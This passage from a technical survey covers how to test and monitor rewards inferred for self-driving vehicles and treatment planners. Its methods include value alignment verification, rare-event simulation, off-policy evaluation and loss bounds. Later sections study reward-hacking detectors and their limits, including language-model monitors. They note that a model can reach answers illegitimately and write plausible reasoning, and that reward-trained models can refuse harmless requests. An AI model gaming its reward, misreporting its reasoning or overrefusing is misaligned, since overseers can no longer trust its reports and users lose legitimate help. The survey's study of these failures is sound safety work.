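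Sampled trips can also miss rare events. If they contain no collision, rewards with collision weights of 100,000 and 1,000,000 give the same average. Calculating the average from a known collision probability avoids this problem.

### Comparing rewards when nobody knows the true one

These distances are most useful in benchmarks, where the true reward is available. The true reward is unknown for a real vehicle or hospital, so Gleave and colleagues suggest inferring several rewards with different methods or data and grouping those that are close together. They consider a larger group more likely to be right because several methods produced similar rewards.

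Disagreement between two inferred rewards is a more reliable signal than agreement. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the two rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one is 0.2 or more from the true reward, whatever that is. If the distance is well above that between a reward and its shaped copy, work should stop until someone finds the cause.

Agreement between teams is much weaker evidence, because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose three teams study the same drivers, who believe collisions are ten times rarer than they are. All three teams assume, as a fourth probably would, that the drivers know the real risk. They infer collision weights of 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000. If the options are the short route, the long route and driving the long route slowly, these rewards are within 0.01 of each other by the STARC distance, but each is about 0.55 from the true one.

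The rewards being compared therefore need different sources of error. One might come from recorded driving, another from direct questions about risk and a third from accident costs. They should also be based on different behavioural models, since the earlier sensitivity results show how far one wrong assumption can shift an inferred reward. Even then, all three could omit an outcome that nobody thought to measure.

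### A driving test for rewards

Held-out preferences are usually a broad sample. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead look for the smallest set of questions that is enough to determine whether a machine's reward leads to the right decisions. They compare this set to a driver's test that works for any candidate.

Their main result assumes that the human's and the machine's rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the machine acts optimally for its own reward. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature after action $a$ in state $s$, if the human's best policy takes over from there. A machine with weights $w'$ passes if

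$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ that is best under the human's reward and every action $b$ that is not. The inequality has to be strict. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would pass.

Many of these conditions are redundant. In the two-route example, the features are minutes and collisions, and choosing the long route requires a collision weight above about 222,000 minutes. Elsewhere in the city, people accept two extra collisions per million trips to save five minutes, which requires a weight below $5/0.000002 = 2{,}500{,}000$. A hundred other junctions might give looser limits, such as "above 50,000", that add nothing. It is then enough to check that the inferred weight lies between the two tightest limits, because any weight in that range leads to the right choice at every junction. The inferred weight of 100,000 fails this check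 because it is below the lower limit.

Brown and colleagues prove that the machine can answer such a test by revealing its weights, its rewards in sample states, the values of its states and actions, or its preferences between trajectories. Observing its actions alone cannot prove exact alignment. But if the tester can design the environments, observing the policy in two of them can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite family.

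A wrong answer is a reason to stop, because it identifies a decision that the reward gets wrong. A pass is reliable only if the test's assumptions hold. The test needs the human's reward as a reference, and if that reference is itself inferred, it can contain the same mistake as the reward under test. If the shared features leave out a school, no question can include it. Brown and colleagues also studied people who can only state preferences, including in a simulated driving task, but the tests for that case are approximate. The method suits a planner with a few named weights much better than one whose reward is a large neural network.

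### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

A buyer may receive a trained model without the reward used to train it. The buyer then has to infer the reward from the model's behaviour, after the training has already been paid for. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer the reward for language models by comparing a model's answers before and after training on it.

For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained model and several from the original. It fits a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer, using the same kind of exponential choice rule as DriveIRL. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the reward network's internal signals into features, so each score becomes a sum of contributions from these features. People can then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly to see what it responds to.

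To find suspicious features, the method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of answers that scored highly for bad reasons. It flags a feature if the feature's average contribution to those answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. In a model that had learned to write long answers, it flagged 22 features corresponding to wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding.

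Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five known reward models. They trained a small Llama 2 language model on each one and gave the method only the answers. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and known rewards averaged 0.865 and ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. The two rewards agreed on 86% of pairs on average. With GPT-4 as the judge, new models trained on the reconstructed rewards won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons with the originals. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 could not tell them apart.

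In three more tests with known kinds of reward hacking, the suspicious features gave a hacked answer a higher warning score than an unhacked one 86% to 91% of the time. The original reward score and simple rules, such as checking length, did so 58% to 79% of the time. Penalising those features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

Beigi and colleagues tested their method on text, not on vehicles or treatment planners. An assessor could try something similar by comparing a planner's choices in the same scenes before and after training, and a feature that nobody can justify would be a reason to withhold the system. But the method needs examples of a fault, so it may miss one that nobody has seen, and the 14% of pairs on which the rewards disagreed could include the rare, serious cases. The method also recovers what training rewarded, whether or not people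 wanted it. If the original reward gave a collision a tenth of its true weight, a perfect reconstruction would do the same, and somebody would still have to ask people how much risk they accept.

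## Testing the trained policy before deployment

Developers can most easily test a trained policy by scoring it with the inferred reward, but this test cannot detect errors in the reward itself. If the reward mistakenly favours some behaviour, training steers the policy towards that behaviour, and the same mistake then raises the policy's test score. In the two-route example, this test scores the short route as 1.1 minutes better, although it is 7 minutes worse.

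Tests therefore need outcome measures defined without reference to the reward, preferably before training starts. For a vehicle, these could be journey times, collisions by severity, and injuries inside and outside the vehicle. Collisions are rare, so testers can also count near misses. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's planner in simulation and counted a near miss when the time to a collision fell below 1.5 seconds but no collision followed. For the feeding robot, weighing the spilled food would have been enough.

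A learning program's own estimate of how well its policy will perform is no substitute for a separate test. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose anti-clotting drugs for stroke patients in a Korean registry. Across about 450 training runs, the programs' own estimates of the policies' value were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately fitted model.

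### The rule of three

Even a test that measures the right things can miss the error if it includes too few trips. In 10,000 trips on the short route, the expected number of collisions is 0.1, so about 90% of such tests contain none. In those tests, the only measured difference between the policies is journey time, and the worse policy looks better because its trips are 2 minutes shorter.

To find out how many trips are enough, suppose the true collision rate is $p$ per trip. The probability of $n$ trips without a collision is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. A clean test supports a rate below $p$ with 95% confidence if a system with rate $p$ would pass it only 5% of the time:

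$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1 in 100,000 trips takes about 300,000 collision-free trips, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one collision occurs, the totals rise to about 474,000 and 4.7 million.

A system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. The long route's true collision rate is exactly 1 in a million, so a vehicle that always takes it would complete 3 million trips without a collision only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance, the vehicle's rate would have to be about 1 in 13 million. The calculation assumes that the test trips resemble those after deployment and that the policy stays the same, so much of the evidence may no longer apply after a software update.

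Three million 10-minute trips would occupy 100 vehicles day and night for about seven months. Deaths are rarer still. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes a calculation by the research organisation RAND that showing with 95% confidence that vehicles match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. That is about 12.5 years for 100 vehicles driving continuously at 25 miles an hour. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, but criticises the statistical approximation behind it as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

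Developers usually have evidence about a vehicle's safety besides its test mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, argues that developers should ask how much test driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose earlier evidence makes it 90% likely that the collision rate is 1 in a million trips and 10% likely that it is 1 in 100,000. About 83,000 collision-free trips then raise the probability of the lower rate to 95%. Starting from even odds, this would take about 327,000 trips. The earlier evidence justifies the smaller number of trips only if it could have revealed an error in the reward. A high score on the inferred reward, for example, should not count towards the 90%.

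### Searching for failures

A tester can find some reward errors without waiting for a collision. In a simulated city, the tester offers the vehicle both routes and gradually lengthens the long one. The short route adds a collision risk of 0.000009, and people would accept a detour of up to 9 minutes to avoid it. A vehicle that plans with a weight of 100,000 minutes per collision switches to the short route once the detour exceeds 0.9 minutes. A few dozen simulated trips would expose this difference, even if the buyer has never seen the reward. The cause might be a wrong risk forecast rather than a wrong weight, but the vehicle's choice is unsafe in both cases.

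This test requires a good estimate of each road's true risk. Rare-event simulation can help to supply one by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the tester chose them, the estimated collision rate over $N$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{collision in run } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

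where the bracketed term is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose that every collision on the short route happens when another car cuts in sharply, which occurs on 1 trip in 10,000. The tester simulates 1,000 cut-ins, and 100 end in a collision. The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.0001$, or 1 in 100,000. Random simulation would need about 10 million trips to produce as many collisions. But if sharp cut-ins really happen on 1 trip in 2,000, the true rate is five times the estimate, and simulating only cut-ins would miss any collisions with other causes.

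O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used a version that adjusts $q$ as it runs. On a simulated motorway, it was 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation. The accident probability it estimates depends on an assumed distribution of ordinary traffic, so errors in that distribution carry over to the estimate.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one trip in ten involves a close approach, one in ten of those involves a closer one, and so on for five stages, ending in a collision. The probability of a collision is then $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, but each stage needs only enough runs to estimate a probability of 0.1. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques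 but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

Other methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. Warner and colleagues simulated a car cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's perception of the car's position. Two thousand runs with random errors produced no collisions, which suggests a collision rate below about 1 in 670 such runs. They then tried two search methods for 300 runs each. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find likely errors that lead to a collision, and 94.6% of its runs ended in one. The other method repeatedly retrains a generator on the errors that brought the two vehicles closest together. It produced nine collisions, four of which the truck could not have avoided by braking.

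Both methods deliberately sought out failures, so these percentages do not estimate risk on the road. Warner and colleagues also derived the size of the errors from an assumed sensor specification, not from measurements of real sensors. Their results show that a directed search can quickly find failures even when 2,000 random runs find none. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

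The number of scenarios in a test set is a poor measure of its coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set with only four distinct scenarios. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that made no difference to the vehicle's driving policy.

### Hazard analysis and the limits of simulation

Hazard analysis helps testers decide which scenarios to build. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures to control a system, not only as failures of its parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For each action the system can take, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the system omits the action, takes it in the wrong situation, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for the wrong length of time. For a system that chooses routes, asking when an action would be wrong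 for the situation leads testers to build a scenario in which the faster road is the more dangerous one.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the hazard analysis method STPA to neural-network policies, which have no separate braking or steering module to analyse. They divide the mission into phases and test the policy in each phase under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delayed responses. They then use the failures to revise the reward and the training.

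In one example, researchers used a hand-written reward to train a simulated drone on the whole mission of delivering packages in a forest. They then tested how well it avoided obstacles, with 20 runs in each condition.

| Obstacle | Wind, metres per second | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
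| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Even with one tree and no wind, it broke this rule while succeeding every time, so testers would have missed the problem if they had looked only at the success rate. In most of the failures, it steered away from the obstacle too weakly or too strongly.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those in training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. They ran too few tests to support that conclusion. At 95% confidence, one failure in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, and even no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. The tests are better evidence of where the drone fails than of where it is safe. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, slides from 2025, the team reports that adding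 wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. After training a policy on one disturbance, developers need to test it on others it has not encountered.

All these flights took place in a simulator, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that real flights may reveal failures the simulator cannot reproduce. If real gusts are more sudden than the simulated wind, the true success rates could be lower than the estimates. Running more simulated flights would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

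Running some tests in reality can correct a simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested policies in the same situations in reality and in simulation, then used the difference to adjust the results of many further simulations. Suppose a drone succeeds in 95% of 1,000 simulated flights. In 50 further situations tested both ways, it succeeds 48 times in simulation and 43 times in reality. That is 10 percentage points lower in reality, so the corrected estimate is 85%. The margin of error depends heavily on those 50 situations.

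In Badithela and colleagues' tests on robot arms, this method saved 20–25% of the real trials needed for an equally precise result, but it saved none when simulation and reality differed too much. It offers little direct help with rare collisions, because a few hundred real trips would probably include none to compare. It can still check things that happen on every trip, such as braking distances and gaps between vehicles, which the rare-event simulation relies on.

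### Off-policy evaluation

Hospitals cannot ethically try out thousands of risky treatment choices to see which ones harm patients. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a new policy's results from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. A common method is importance sampling again, with doctors in place of the tester who chose the conditions. Each patient's outcome gets the weight

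$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment at step $t$, and $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the doctors would.

Suppose there are 1,000 records with ten decisions each, and at every decision the doctors had a 60% chance of choosing what the new policy recommends. Only about 0.6% of the records ($0.6^{10}$), or six, would match the policy at all ten. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, those six records each have a weight of about 165 and the rest have a weight of zero. If five of the six patients survived, the estimated survival rate is $5 \times 165/1{,}000$, or 83%. With eight matching records and eight survivors, the same formula would give 132%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records keeps the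 estimate from exceeding 100%, but one more death among the six patients would still lower it by 17 points.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used real sepsis records and found that an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Shorter records were more likely to keep a non-zero weight because they contain fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors can disagree. The patients with non-zero weight stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

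When the weights are unequal but none is zero, the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) reports effective sample sizes of about 1 to 2 for learned policies on 500 held-out sepsis patients. For one policy, one patient had more than 99.9% of the total weight. In Rhee's stroke study, the effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94, far below the 10% that Rhee recommends. An assessor should ask for the effective sample size before looking at the estimated benefit.

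Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the extreme weights by training a model to predict the return that follows each treatment under the new policy. It can learn from every record, but where doctors seldom gave the recommended treatment, the result depends on the model's extrapolation. Developers can also limit the new policy to treatments that doctors often chose. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this and also suggest evaluating policies that recommend several options with different probabilities, so that more records contribute to the estimate.

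Off-policy evaluation can also favour a clearly bad policy. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to do better than every other policy, including the doctors'. The only records that matched it came from patients who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a related failure. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so a policy that did would match hardly any records of patients who died, and the estimate would leave out most of the deaths.

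### Missing harms and unrecorded reasons

A larger effective sample does not help if the recorded outcome omits the harm. If a hospital records only whether patients were alive after 90 days, two policies that save equally many lives get the same score, even if one leaves more survivors with kidney failure. An evaluation based on a vehicle log that contains journey times but not collisions would favour the short route, however many trips the log covered. The assessor has to add the missing outcome from another source, such as records of later hospital visits or insurance claims.

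Unrecorded reasons for past decisions cause a different error. In the ventilator example, half the patients had strong coughs, and doctors took only those patients off the ventilator, but the records did not mention coughs. A new policy that takes everyone off matches half the records, each of which gets a weight of 2. The matching records contain only patients with strong coughs, whose risk is 5%, so the estimated value is $1 - 0.05 \times 5 = 0.75$ per patient. The true risk across both groups is 32.5%, so the true value is $1 - 0.325 \times 5 = -0.625$.

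The doctors' own policy is worth 0.375, so the evaluation ranks a much worse policy above it. The effective sample size is half of all the records, which would normally be reassuring. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the records include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Clinicians have to judge this from their knowledge of how they make treatment decisions.

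Even a recorded factor can mislead if it affects the reward. Rhee's reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on the stroke's severity. When the reward also included a penalty for early deterioration, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy was better than the doctors' ($p = 0.0002$), but only by about 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6. Rhee then used a model to predict disability and deterioration from each patient's condition before treatment, and subtracted these predictions from the actual outcomes. The gain fell to about 0.015 of a point and was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.29$).

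A standard check for unrecorded influences missed the problem because severity was in the records and had entered through the reward. A separate comparison of the treatments on an independent outcome, further strokes, found no significant reduction, which supported the more cautious conclusion. Rhee acknowledges that the subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by a conservative estimate, and that the data come from a single registry. Still, the subtraction is a useful test for any treatment policy whose reward depends on how patients fared.

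### High-confidence bounds on policy loss

When nobody knows the true reward, an assessor can ask how badly the policy would do under each reward that fits the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this question into an upper bound on regret, which they call policy loss. They start with a prior distribution over rewards and update it with the demonstrations $D$:

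$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ comes from the Boltzmann model. The method draws many rewards from the updated distribution and scales them to the same total weight so that losses are comparable. For each reward, it calculates the loss, which is the best policy's expected return minus that of the policy under test. With 1,000 independent draws, the 961st smallest loss is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the 95th percentile of the loss over the updated distribution.

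In 200 random grid worlds, this bound was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time, even with few demonstrations. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new one with just one. Brown and Niekum also compared three policies in a simple driving simulator, using one demonstration of safe driving. The table compares their bound with one based only on how often each policy was in each lane or in a collision. A smaller bound suggests a better policy.

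| Policy | Collisions | Bound from frequencies | Bayesian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The frequency-based bound ranked the safe policy last because it chose lanes differently from the demonstrator. The Bayesian bound ranked all three policies correctly because rewards that ignore collisions were unlikely given the demonstrator's choices. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) extended such bounds to image demonstrations, which are closer to what a vehicle's cameras record.

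The confidence level covers uncertainty about the reward only if the behavioural model is right. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who acted randomly 20% of the time. When $\beta$ was set to 50, which assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds. An error in $\beta$ matters more in this method than when a system only maximises the inferred reward, because the reward's scale is fixed and cannot change to compensate for the error.

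A mistaken belief among the demonstrators does more damage. If the drivers in the two-route example underestimate the risk tenfold and the program does not allow for this, then after enough demonstrations nearly all the plausible collision weights will be close to 100,000. The short route is best under all of these weights, so the bound on the loss is zero, but the true loss is 7 minutes a trip. More demonstrations by the same drivers would only narrow the estimate around the wrong weight.

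An assessor can repeat the calculation under several behavioural models and use the largest bound, but this accounts only for driver mistakes that the assessor thinks to include. If the models include drivers who underestimate the risk by up to a factor of ten, weights of around a million become plausible, and the largest plausible loss rises to about 7 minutes.

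## Monitoring the system in operation

Tests and loss bounds depend on assumptions that may be wrong after deployment, so operators need to be able to detect reward errors while the system is running. They can monitor the system's inputs, its choices, people's reactions and the consequences. The earliest signals leave the most time to act but are the least closely connected to harm. The delays in this table assume a busy fleet or hospital.

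| What the monitor observes | Sign of trouble | Delay | Likely false alarms | Reward errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Readings unlike the training data | Moments | Harmless novelty, such as new road markings | Errors that affect familiar situations |
| Actions | Choices unlike those of a trusted policy | Seconds to days | Improvements on the trusted policy | Errors that the trusted policy shares |
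| Several inferred rewards | Disagreement about the best action | Moments | Near-ties between good actions | Errors that all the rewards share |
| Human overrides | Frequent takeovers or rejected advice | Seconds to days | Missed turns, impatience, personal habits | Errors that look normal to the person |
| Near misses | More close calls than expected | Hours to weeks | Bad weather, heavy traffic, faulty sensors | Harm without a close call beforehand |
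| Harmful outcomes | More injuries or deaths than expected | Weeks to years | Chance, sicker patients | Harms that nobody records |

### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the search for inputs unlike those in the training data. A simple method measures how far a reading $x$ lies from the training average $\mu$, allowing for how the readings normally vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

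Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training data. A speed of 100 kilometres per hour is normal on a motorway and a gap of 3 metres is normal in a queue, but the two together give a high score. Other detectors predict the next state from the current state and action, then measure the prediction error. They can detect a change such as weak brakes, even though each reading may look normal.

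*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably found corrupted observations and sudden switches in conditions, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained hard to detect. If the same holds for vehicles, a covered camera would be easier to detect than one whose images arrive late.

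None of these detectors tests whether the reward is wrong. In the two-route example, the faulty vehicle takes the short route on ordinary mornings, along a road well covered in its training, so its readings are familiar. Its traffic forecasts may also be accurate, and the policy's confidence is high because the short route clearly scores higher on the inferred reward. Even an input detector that works perfectly will therefore raise no alarm on these trips.

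Making the detector more sensitive would not help. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts. It also found that predicting transitions forwards alone gave better results than comparing the likelihood of each transition forwards and backwards.

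Input monitoring is still worthwhile, because an inferred reward is least reliable in situations that its data did not cover. For example, the feeding robot's reward was wrong when the spoon was behind the person's head. An alarm in that situation would have been a good reason to stop trusting the reward's scores, even though it could not have shown whether they were wrong.

### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

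An operator can run a trusted policy in the background and record where it would have acted differently from the deployed system. Pan and colleagues tested this on policies trained with their flawed rewards for traffic and epidemics. For each task, they chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results as the trusted policy. One of the researchers labelled the other policies acceptable or problematic by their true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones.

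The detectors compared the two policies' action probabilities in the states that the unknown policy reached. They measured the difference with either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities match. They then took either the mean of this difference over a simulated run or its range, the largest value minus the smallest.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The F-1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies found. The table shows the highest F-1 score among the three detectors. The last column is calculated from the number of policies in each group.

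| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger | Best F-1 | F-1 from flagging every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight on a penalty | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merge, average speed replaces commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 0.842 | 0.467 |
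| Bottleneck, wrong weight on a penalty | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% | 0.923 | 0.632 |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and no detector was best on all of them. The two based on means did little better than guessing in the merge case where large networks stopped cars on the slip road, although that was the clearest failure. The F-1 scores overstate how well the detectors work. On the first task, flagging every policy would have scored as well as the best detector. The samples are also small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to compare, so a change in one pair would move the AUROC by almost five percentage points.

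Averages can hide a rare but serious change. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a language model can exploit an unusual feature of its reward while its overall distance from a reference model hardly changes. If a treatment planner recommended a dangerous dose once in 10,000 decisions, the mean difference in actions would barely change. An operator should record the largest individual differences as well as the average.

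Small differences in actions can also accumulate. In the glucose simulator used by Laidlaw and colleagues, one policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the trusted policy, but this led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. This suggests that a monitor should track the patient's glucose as well as the doses. However, Laidlaw and colleagues used their comparison of visited situations only in training and did not test it as an alarm.

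A policy that differs from a trusted one may be better rather than worse. Suppose the trusted vehicle takes each of the two routes half the time. A faulty policy that always takes the short route differs from it exactly as much as a better policy that always takes the long one. Opryshko and colleagues ran into the same problem in their grid worlds. A large difference is therefore a reason for someone to review the policy's choices, but it does not by itself show whether the reward is wrong.

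### More general detectors of reward hacking

Later detectors cover more kinds of behaviour than Pan and colleagues' detectors, but the results are hard to compare because the tasks differ. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors in games, grid worlds and simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking.

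Two of the six detectors compare the training reward with the true reward, which an operator usually cannot observe. The other four check for unusual sequences of actions, odd patterns in the reward signal, implausibly high scores and changes to the program that calculates the reward. Checking for changes to the program would be useful in a vehicle that scores trajectories while driving, because it could reveal tampering after approval. It would not detect a mistake in the approved reward itself.

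The share of correct alarms would also fall where reward hacking is rare. If reward hacking occurred in a fifth of the labelled episodes, the published figures would imply a false alarm in about 5.6% of normal episodes. In a fleet where only one trip in 1,000 involves reward hacking, about one in 70 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

Some monitors use a language model to read a record of another model's work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 5,021 text records without training them for the task. The best had an AUROC of 0.962. For the four strongest models tested on all the data, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on records of agents using tools over several turns than on the other records. The tool-use records are closer to real operation, but they also differ from the others in subject, length and labelling, so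 the cause of the drop is unclear. None of the records involved a vehicle or a patient. A language model's stated reasoning is also unreliable evidence of how it reached a result, because the model can obtain an answer illegitimately and then write plausible steps leading to it.

### Disagreement among inferred rewards

If developers have inferred several rewards, the system can compare the action each one ranks highest at every decision. When these actions differ, the system has good reason to ask a person or choose a cautious default, although some differences will be false alarms because the actions are almost equally good. The rewards may still agree on a bad action if they share a mistake.

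For example, the three teams that studied the same misinformed drivers would estimate the cost of the short route at 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1 minutes, while its true cost is 18. Their estimates differ by at most 0.2 minutes, but all three are wrong by about 9.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general reason. Suppose each of $J$ rewards has an error made up of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u$, all independent of one another and with an average of zero. If disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, then

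$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The part of the error that all the rewards share does not appear in their disagreement, and adding more rewards does not reduce it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect this error from the scores alone, because adding some amount to an option's true value and subtracting the same amount from every reward's error leaves the scores unchanged.

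*Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already observed this effect in practice in language models. Groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not stop it, because the trained model moved towards answers that all the reward models overrated. Afrin and Shihab's proof shows why better statistics on the same scores would not be enough. The operator needs outside evidence, such as crash records or people's answers about how much risk they would accept.

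This outside evidence can also be wrong. If interview answers are noisy, the noise adds to every reward's apparent error and looks just like a mistake that all the rewards share. Afrin and Shihab suggest measuring the errors against two outside sources whose mistakes are independent. The operator then calculates the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels out noise that comes from only one source. For a vehicle, the two sources could be accident costs and direct questions about risk.

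### Overrides by drivers and doctors

When a person overrides the system, by taking over from it or rejecting its advice, the operator gets a quick signal based on information the system may lack. But the total number of overrides mixes safety problems with missed turns, as the Chinese takeover records showed, so an operator should count overrides by reason and situation.

Overrides can even favour the wrong reward. A passenger on the faulty policy's short route sees a normal, fast trip and has no reason to intervene. A passenger on the sound policy's long route may notice that the other road is quicker and change the destination settings to use it. Passengers then override the sound policy more often than the faulty one, and a developer who retrained the reward on those overrides would lower the collision weight further.

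If people override the system less often over time, the system may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. Operators can find out which by having drivers or doctors work in a simulator where some recommendations are clearly wrong, then measuring how many of those they reject. In real use, the log should record what the system proposed, what the person chose and why, and what information each had.

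### A near-miss alarm

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so they can reveal a dangerous policy sooner. Suppose they occur on 1% of trips under the faulty policy and on 0.1% under the sound one. In 700 trips, the expected number $\lambda$ is 7 under the faulty policy and 0.7 under the sound one. If trips are independent, the probability of at least three near misses is approximately

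$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

By this calculation, an alarm set at three or more near misses in 700 trips would catch the faulty policy about 97% of the time and go off for the sound one about 3% of the time. The faulty policy would cause an expected 0.007 collisions in those trips. By the rule of three, ruling out a collision rate as high as the short route's would take about 300,000 trips without a collision.

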